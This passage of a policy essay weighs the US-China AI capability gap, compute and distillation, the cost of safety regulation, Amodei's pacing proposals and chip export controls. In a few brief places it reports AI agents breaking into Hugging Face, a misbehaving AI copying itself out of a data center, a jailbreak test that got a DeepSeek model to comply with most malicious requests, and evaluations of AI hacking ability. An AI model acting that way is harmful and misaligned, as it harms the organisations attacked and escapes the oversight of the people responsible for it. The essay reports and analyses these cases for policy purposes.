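| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so the test cannot show how much better one is. The puzzles and PortBench use problems that are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested two months. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

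The lag then seemed to shrink. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), performed about as well as an American model from the previous December. In July, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building web pages, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index that heavily weights coding and office tasks. On Epoch's index, it was four to five months behind.

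Kimi K3 was weaker still at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models could use each of 41 known flaws to take full control of a program. Kimi K3 succeeded with none of them, while the best models succeeded with 20 on average.

By autumn, measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models disagreed. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a record low gap of 3 percent in October, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic on the LiveBench benchmark. At the end of November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies had released stronger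 models in between, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could grow to nine months. Most estimates for 2026 that express the gap in time put it at four to eight months.

These figures all measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model, and it is longer than the backward-looking gap if the leaders are speeding up. From the trends up to July, scaling01 predicted that Chinese developers would need about 11 months to match the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Public comparisons also understate the lag behind the models American laboratories use internally, because American companies finish models before they announce them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access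 to Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

### What lets developers manage with less

Chinese developers have kept up partly because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls an idea that saves compute a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of two lets a developer train an equally good model for half the cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guessed in early 2025 that such improvements were cutting that cost to a quarter each year.

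At that rate, a developer seven months behind the leader needs less than half the compute the leader used. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall about 20 months behind if it had no other help. Chinese developers appear to have trained their main models of 2025 with less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-5, yet they trailed by about seven months. These figures are rough, but the gap between 20 months and seven is big enough to suggest that something besides the general fall in compute requirements helped them.

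One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model can write worked solutions for the weaker one to imitate, or grade the weaker one's attempts. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

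Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Scaling01 noticed that the scores of Chinese models began rising faster than those of American ones between August and October 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation began. The same pattern would appear if following were easier than leading, or if Chinese developers had started training for popular benchmarks. American companies have recently made distillation harder, for instance by hiding their models' reasoning. If Chinese models fall further behind over the coming months, this could be the reason, but so could the new limits on renting chips abroad, which came at almost the same time.

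Published research helps in a similar way, since one company pays for the experiments and everyone gets the multiplier. The leading American companies have published much less about their models since about 2023. Heim points out that ideas still leak when researchers talk at parties in San Francisco, and that a thief who copies a finished model's weights can skip the training altogether. Developers don't need to steal an open-weight model, because they can download it and adapt it for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Chinese companies now publish many of the best open-weight models.

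All of this helps a developer follow the leaders, but it is less useful for overtaking them, because a developer can only distil a model that already exists. The leaders can also make the same savings, and they usually use them to train something better. Amodei argues that this is why cheaper training has not reduced the demand for chips.

### What makes a shortage hurt more

Until 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more text. They have since added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that this stage was still so new that raising its budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could build good reasoning models at low cost. He expected that to change quickly as companies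 raised their budgets to hundreds of millions of dollars.

According to Baptista and Chen's report for Reuters, Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, on the same base model as GLM-5.2. It attributed the new model's hacking skills to more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks, but has not said how much compute this took. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts the model's benchmark results as genuine but considers it probably narrower than its leading American competitors.

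Reasoning models also need more compute for inference. A model that reasons for ten seconds before answering occupies the chips about ten times as long as one that answers in a second. With the same chips, a company then has to serve fewer people or limit how long the model reasons. This may constrain Chinese developers more than their benchmark results suggest, because running a benchmark once takes fewer chips than running a successful product all day.

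The effect could be largest in AI research itself. Heim argues that a company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI agents, each doing some of the work of an engineer. If their work leads to better models, which are then better at research, a lead in compute turns into a growing lead in ability. Amodei thinks that even a temporary American lead might become permanent this way. But discoveries spread, and so far they have spread fast enough to keep the public lag under a year for most of the period since 2023, although AI did much less of the research for most of that time.

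### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that did the most to make people doubt the value of export controls, started with a good supply of chips. It reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the United States restricted them. By early 2025 it reportedly also had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s that cost about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was a third to a half of what the major American AI companies had.

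In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best American models on some tasks. The company put the cost of the training run at about $6 million. That figure covers only one successful run and leaves out the chips, the staff and the failed experiments, though many readers compared it with the billions that American companies spend in total. Epoch estimates that the run took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 50,000 chips two days if they all performed like H100s. DeepSeek needed the rest of its compute for experiments to work out what to train.

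Amodei thought V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. DeepSeek did have new ideas, such as a more efficient way of storing what the model has already processed. R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025 and briefly cut Nvidia's share price by 17 percent, added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3, probably at very little cost. Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls and ran a competitor, but later measurements support his view. CAISI found V4 Pro about eight months behind American models in 2026. V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

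DeepSeek is now training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the work told the Wall Street Journal. This would be a big change, because Blablová and Rahman counted 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western chips. Huawei's own published training runs used only several thousand Ascends. Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Ascends for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

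That division makes sense because training demands more of the hardware. Copies of a finished model can run independently, so a chip that fails interrupts only a few users. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and one failure can stop them all. Huawei's software also has a reputation for crashing. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use more electricity and are harder to coordinate.

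If V5 succeeds and DeepSeek trained it mainly on Ascends, then Chinese chips can support large training runs, and the remaining limit is how many of them Huawei can make. A late or disappointing V5 would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the chips, the software, a lack of compute for experiments, or a mistake by DeepSeek.

### What legal thresholds miss

Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of many models. The table compares some of these estimates with the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

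| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
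| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Of the Chinese models with training compute estimates up to the end of 2025, only Qwen3-Max is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and none comes near the American threshold of 10^26. The main models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all used between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Chinese models of 2026 are larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), but like most large models it uses only some of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. If Kimi K3 uses about 3 percent of its parameters at a time, as Kimi K2 did, and Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, the first stage of training took 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add to that. Kimi K3 is therefore probably near or above the EU's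 threshold but well below the American one.

A compute threshold meant to identify dangerous models can miss the more capable ones. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than Grok 3, which came out less than nine months earlier and used about 80 times as much compute. A rule set at 10^26 FLOP covers only Grok 3. Grok 3 may have been unusually inefficient, but better algorithms could cause the same problem even if it wasn't. If Amodei's fourfold yearly saving came entirely from better algorithms, an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 after about 20 months.

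A compute threshold is still useful because it covers most of the models that reach a new level of ability first, whose risks nobody has studied yet. It works badly for models that reach the same level later with less compute, as most leading Chinese models have so far. GLM-5.3 is the clearest example, since its hacking ability improved sharply without a new base model. Regulators who want to cover such models need to test what the models can do, or keep lowering the threshold and accept that it will apply to many harmless models too.

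### Military uses

Many military uses of AI need far less compute than this. A drone that recognises vehicles has to run its model on a small onboard computer, and a program that sorts satellite images or plans deliveries of spare parts can also be small. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a chatbot for military intelligence work. They started from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released. Training that version took roughly 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the EU's threshold. This shows that Chinese military researchers could build such a chatbot from a free model with little compute, but not that the army ever used it.

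Hacking is different, because better general models are also much better at hacking. The British and American tests included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. No one was defending the network, so completing the attack does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected military system.

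China is a matter of months behind in AI hacking capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight model in June was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.3, which came later, was six to seven months behind, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including the Chinese military, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

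Running such models does not take many chips by national standards either. At a few dozen chips per copy, a thousand copies working around the clock would need tens of thousands of chips, or 1 to 2 percent of the compute Chinese companies can use. A government that considered this important could reassign chips from chatbots and video apps.

China already has enough compute for the drones, image analysis and hacking tools of 2026. Compute would limit its military power much more if Amodei is right about future AI. He expects AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, and argues that training it will take millions of chips. Whoever has it could then run huge numbers of copies on weapons research and other work. A shortage of chips would make it much harder both to create such a system and to use it widely.

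## Can a country regulate its own AI developers if China does not follow?

A government can impose rules on the AI companies within its borders, but it has little hold over companies in China. Many American politicians conclude that strict rules would only hand China the lead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Regulation slows domestic developers down.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down.
3. The country therefore loses its lead.
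4. Losing the lead is worse than the risk the rule removes.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and so "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* finds the same argument in earlier disputes over data privacy and the break-up of large technology companies. Even Dario Amodei, who wants his own industry regulated, called the argument "absolutely correct" in an early 2025 interview (ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*).

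The steps are consistent with each other, but each is a matter of degree. A rule that delays developers by a week would not threaten a lead of about seven months, but a one-year delay could.

### What safety rules cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety rules under discussion in late 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly ask large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, each spend $5 million to $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work, about a thousandth of the cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay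 would raise this to about 1 percent of the training cost. He added another 1 percent for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. With the total at 2 percent, American developers who could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

A cost increase can be expressed as a delay. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the doubling every six months that Sastry and colleagues found. A developer whose costs rise by 2 percent then reaches any given size of training run about five days late (ln(1.02) / ln(4.5) = 0.013 years). By the same formula, a tenfold advantage in compute is a lead of about 18 months, which fits Alexander's range of one to two years.

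Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and lawmakers passed ten such rules. He thinks export controls would still matter far more. But ten rules that each add 10 percent would multiply the cost of training by 2.6, which is equivalent to losing seven and a half months, the whole measured lead. A country can therefore regulate its own developers and stay ahead only if the rules add little to the cost of training.

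Mandatory waiting sets a developer back more than its budget shows, because a company cannot buy the time back. Even if the paperwork is free, a 30-day wait sets a developer back as far as a 13 percent rise in training costs. But a rule adds almost no burden if developers already do what it requires. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the major American laboratories all test their models before release. A law that requires testing mainly stops a less careful company from skipping it.

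Developers might also move abroad to escape an expensive rule, and the country would lose its lead in AI and its oversight of them. Moving is harder for AI companies than for most software firms because most AI compute is in the United States. The United States could still regulate a company that moved its offices but kept renting American data centers.

### Would Chinese developers keep going?

Chinese developers get some of their speed from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. Distillation is the best-known form. A developer that is a few months behind can also copy methods that others have shown to work, steal secrets, and buy older training data and practice tasks at a fraction of the original price.

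ChinaTalk bases its estimate of how much this helps on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and the institute calculated that this should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about half, or 6.5 months, which leaves a lag close to the one observed. ChinaTalk thinks the other forms of drafting make the total benefit somewhat larger.

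If this is right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. They could still catch up with existing models, but would then have to find the next improvements themselves, with much less compute for experiments. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone without losing its lead.

The 6.5-month figure is the weak point, because the institute had little evidence to calibrate it against, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments in distilling its own R1 model. If Chinese developers have kept up through better algorithms instead, they will keep advancing whatever American companies do. ChinaTalk doubts this, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and should find more such improvements. That expectation is sensible, but it is not based on measurement.

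Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences against distillation have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see which files a model edits and which tests it runs. Alibaba's distillation campaign, disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. If the defences work, an American slowdown will have less effect on China, but Chinese developers will start further behind.

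Chinese developers may slow down for their own reasons. The Chinese government has never put AI leadership above everything else. Navigating AI Risks notes that its 2021 crackdown on technology companies cut their market value by about $1 trillion, and that it has required security assessments of recommendation algorithms since 2022. But these measures were mostly about political control and market power, so they are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown for safety. The chip shortage is a better reason to expect one. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has said the company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years. The article predicts that smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot will suffer more because they have no other business to support them.

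### Which rules use up the lead

Some rules depend far more than others on what China does. The table gives rough costs. The figure for testing uses the growth rate above, and the figure for the cut in compute uses the Institute for Progress's estimate.

| Rule | Cost to the developer | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and published safety plans | Days at most | Almost none |
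| Tests for dangerous abilities | About five days, or more if release has to wait for the results | Almost none |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Weeks for a company that has to catch up, little afterwards | Slows them |
| Holding back a finished model | Months of sales, but little research | Delays distillation |
| Waiting before a new model may help build the next | Up to the full wait, for every generation | Little |
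| Halving training compute once | About three months | Little |
| A fixed cap on training compute | Grows for as long as the cap lasts | None until they reach the cap |

Security rules can make AI safer without helping a rival. Protecting a model's weights from Chinese spies also makes it harder for a misbehaving AI system to copy itself out of the data center. The work can take time, though, and Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security.

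Rules that hold back finished models also reduce the American lead less than they seem to. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies' researchers can keep working during such a delay, while Chinese developers have no new model to distil. The best Chinese model may then look as good as the best American model on sale without having gained on the models American companies use internally. *America First*, an essay on the same question, also argues that releases can slow without slowing progress inside the companies, but calls this speculation. A delay still costs the companies revenue they need to buy chips.

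Limits on compute cost less than most people would guess if the cut happens only once. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so each halving is worth a quarter of that, a little over three months. American developers could give up half their compute and still have eight times as much as their Chinese competitors. (This estimate gives compute less value in time than the simpler formula above, probably because it allows for improving algorithms. By this measure a 2 percent cost is worth only about three days.)

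A permanent cap would erode the American lead much more. Suppose a law froze American training runs at their present size while Chinese runs, starting at a tenth of that size, grew 4.5-fold a year. The Chinese runs would reach the cap in about 18 months. Chip shortages would probably slow this growth, but the American lead would keep shrinking. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the cap rise every year, or by agreeing in advance to drop it if Chinese developers came close.

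Most of what Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) belongs near the top of the table. He asked for security standards, prompt incident reports and mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. He also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks, which could delay a developer by months but would not stop its research.

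Some rules may weaken a country's position without slowing its development of frontier models. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess the risk of discrimination every year. Alexander thinks China's best chance is to put slightly weaker models to use faster, in factories and on the battlefield. If he is right, people worried about China should scrutinize rules like Colorado's more closely than safety tests for a few rich companies.

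### The 2026 proposals

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so their request would not reduce the US lead over China.

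Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A law can solve this among American companies because it binds them all, as Amodei pointed out in the 2025 interview, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. The dilemma between the two countries is less severe if Chinese developers need new American models to keep up their speed, because they would then not get the full benefit of racing alone.

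By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, or Chinese developers will overtake them. A lead of seven months is too short for even one extra year, unless China slows down as well or the lead grows.

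Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A government agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

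Successive waits would seem to use up the American lead quickly. Three 90-day waits add up to almost nine months, which is more than the seven months by which Chinese models trail on average. Three 60-day waits add up to just under six months.

Those are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. The work done in a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the developer loses *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model speeds up research by 20 percent, the developer loses 15 days in a 90-day wait and a month and a half in three waits. If it doubles the speed, the developer loses about four and a half months in three waits. The rule therefore delays research only slightly while AI helps a little with it, but much more when AI can do most of the research,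 which is when Amodei most wants the rule.

That is also when a competitor without such a rule would gain the most. But a Chinese developer would first have to build a model good enough to speed up its own research, and it would have less compute for running copies of that model. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and, like Heim, argues that it matters more as AI improves. He also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies cannot. If five American companies split the country's compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's, a much smaller lead than the national totals suggest.

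If a company may sell its new model before the wait ends, Chinese developers can distil it or use it for research while the company's own researchers still cannot. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the company to delay the release until the wait is over, though the company would lose some revenue.

Anthropic already follows a weaker version. It waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable ones, and it has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because he thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Smaller-scale work continues and will make up part of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

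Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check the delay. This is a fair complaint about a voluntary promise and one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside every company. Other critics disagree with the plan itself. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even pacing goes too far.

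### Building a lead in order to spend it

Amodei proposes to lengthen the United States' lead over China first. In the 2025 interview, he imagined a two-year lead and said the United States could use six months of it to make its own systems safe. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, turned this idea into two scenarios.

In one scenario, the US government stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centers to Chinese companies and acts against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments afraid to regulate.

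A 12-month lead would cover three 90-day waits, even if each delayed developers by the full 90 days, and leave about three months to spare. Such a lead is plausible, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draft. A 24-month lead would be much harder to reach. It would take a roughly 170-fold advantage at the Institute for Progress's rate of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage. Anthropic expects AI that does AI research to widen the gap further, which could make up the difference, but the companies would then have to speed up the process that Amodei wants to slow down.

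Anthropic, which has been listed on the stock exchange since 19 November, also has money at stake, since the measures it recommends would weaken its Chinese competitors and protect its models from copying. This financial interest does not make its argument wrong, and some people with no stake in the company agree with it, but the interest is a reason to check whether the measures would bring the promised safety.

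In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, doubts that a larger lead over China would make the United States willing to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could do so, and nobody had a clear answer. Benchmarks have shown Chinese models months behind throughout the past year, yet people have kept saying that China is about to win. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse not to regulate.

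A longer lead over China would also not reduce competition among American companies. Their models are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone loses customers to its American rivals long before a Chinese company catches up. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country builds a lead so that it can slow down later. Without a law that makes all American developers slow down, they are likely to use the extra time to race one another.

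### Is losing the lead worse than the risk?

A rule can be worth having even if it reduces a country's lead over China. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 4 to 3 percent and raises the chance that China takes the lead from 10 to 12 percent. The rule is then worth it if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as a Chinese lead. People who worry about human extinction will easily accept that trade, while those who think the catastrophe is a fantasy will reject any rule that reduces the lead. Many disputes that seem to be about China are really about how seriously to take the risk of catastrophe.

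The two dangers are also connected, because a Chinese lead might raise the risk of a catastrophe if Chinese developers are less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which the testers used a common trick to get around models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. These figures concern misuse of existing models, though, and are weak evidence of which country would keep better control of a far more capable one.

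In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A country can lead in some abilities and not others, and a slightly better model does not replace factories, energy, allies or engineers. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Jones (2026) adds that owning the best chips does not make a democracy's use of AI accountable to its citizens.

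These objections are stronger against the general fear of losing than against specific cases. A few months' lead is clearly useful in hacking, for example. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese model had reached that level first, Chinese state hackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

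How much a domestic rule helps also depends on the kind of risk. A rule that keeps an American model from helping criminals protects people only until someone publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, which might be half a year later, but the delay still gives others time to prepare. A domestic rule could do much more to reduce the risk that developers lose control of the first extremely capable system, provided that system is American.

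### Rules that apply where a model is sold

The European Union's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a company places on the European market, wherever the company trained it. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who keeps the required documents and answers to the AI Office. European developers therefore do not compete at home against Chinese companies exempt from the rules, though they may in other markets, such as Brazil or Indonesia.

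This approach works only if the company cares about European customers. A Chinese developer with a large business in Europe has good reason to do the required safety tests, and it may find it simplest to sell the tested model everywhere. One that earns little in Europe can leave the market and go on developing the model for Chinese customers or the Chinese army. Most Chinese models are also still too small to face the strictest requirements.

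Open-weight models are harder to regulate, and most Chinese AI companies release their best models with open weights, according to 80,000 Hours. Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market, so the Commission can act against the developer. But it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, and users can remove the developer's safeguards from those copies. The regulator can still act against European companies that offer the model to customers, but not against a criminal who runs it privately.

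Such rules would reach further if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, refuse dangerous requests or cut off a user at any time. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. After the release of Kimi K3, the hosts of the Sinica Podcast discussed possible Chinese restrictions on exporting models and American restrictions on using them, although Xi Jinping had just reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI.

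## Can the countries that supply the chips limit China's compute without its consent?

A government with no authority over Chinese developers can still try to keep chips from them. The United States has used export controls to do this since October 2022, without China's consent and at first without its own allies. The controls have had some effect. Before they began, Chinese customers brought in about 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Since 2022, China has received only about a tenth of the AI compute sold, counting the chips it makes itself. But that tenth is enough for training runs far above the legal thresholds, and US officials have rewritten the controls almost every year because companies kept finding ways around them.

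### Chips built to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the first rules in October 2022. The United States had long aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chips, but Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, wanted "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. The rules applied to civilian as well as military buyers because, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Chinese policy is to make the best commercial AI available to the army, so restricting only military buyers would not stop the army from getting it.

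Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so BIS also claimed authority over foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools. US law therefore reaches almost every advanced AI chip in the world.

BIS at first restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. BIS later conceded that such chips could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that officials had underestimated what developers could do by combining many weaker chips.

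In October 2023 BIS replaced its test of connection speed with one for performance density, a chip's performance divided by its area. This stops designers from evading the rules by splitting one fast chip into several small, slow ones. The update also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through third parties, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Companies headquartered in China came under the controls wherever they operate. A later policy change left it unclear whether this still included their foreign subsidiaries, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

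Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow at arithmetic but had very fast memory. This was the second time BIS had limited some properties of chips and Nvidia had then sold China a chip that was strong in others.

### Tools and allies

The United States could restrict Nvidia's chips on its own because Nvidia is American, but a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American chipmaking machine may be able to buy a Dutch or Japanese one. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometers (smaller numbers mean finer and better chips). SMIC made the processor with deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older kind than the extreme ultraviolet machines it cannot get.

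The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023, and BIS then widened the American list, apparently to match theirs. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 package as a bet that partners who resisted would eventually agree. BIS later tried to make that more likely. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, its December 2024 update exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls.

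That update also restricted high-bandwidth memory. This may prove the most effective control, because memory is now Huawei's bottleneck. It would have worked sooner if Chinese firms had not had time to stockpile memory.

Allied controls on chipmaking tools still have gaps. The Institute for Progress wants to bar all exports to China of the deep ultraviolet immersion machines that can make AI chips. The Straits Times reports that a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to tighten their rules. Both governments would be giving up sales by their own companies for a policy designed in Washington. But the coalition has more to lose from a gap in the tool controls than from one in the chip controls, because a machine can keep producing chips for years, while a smuggled chip adds only its own performance to China's compute.

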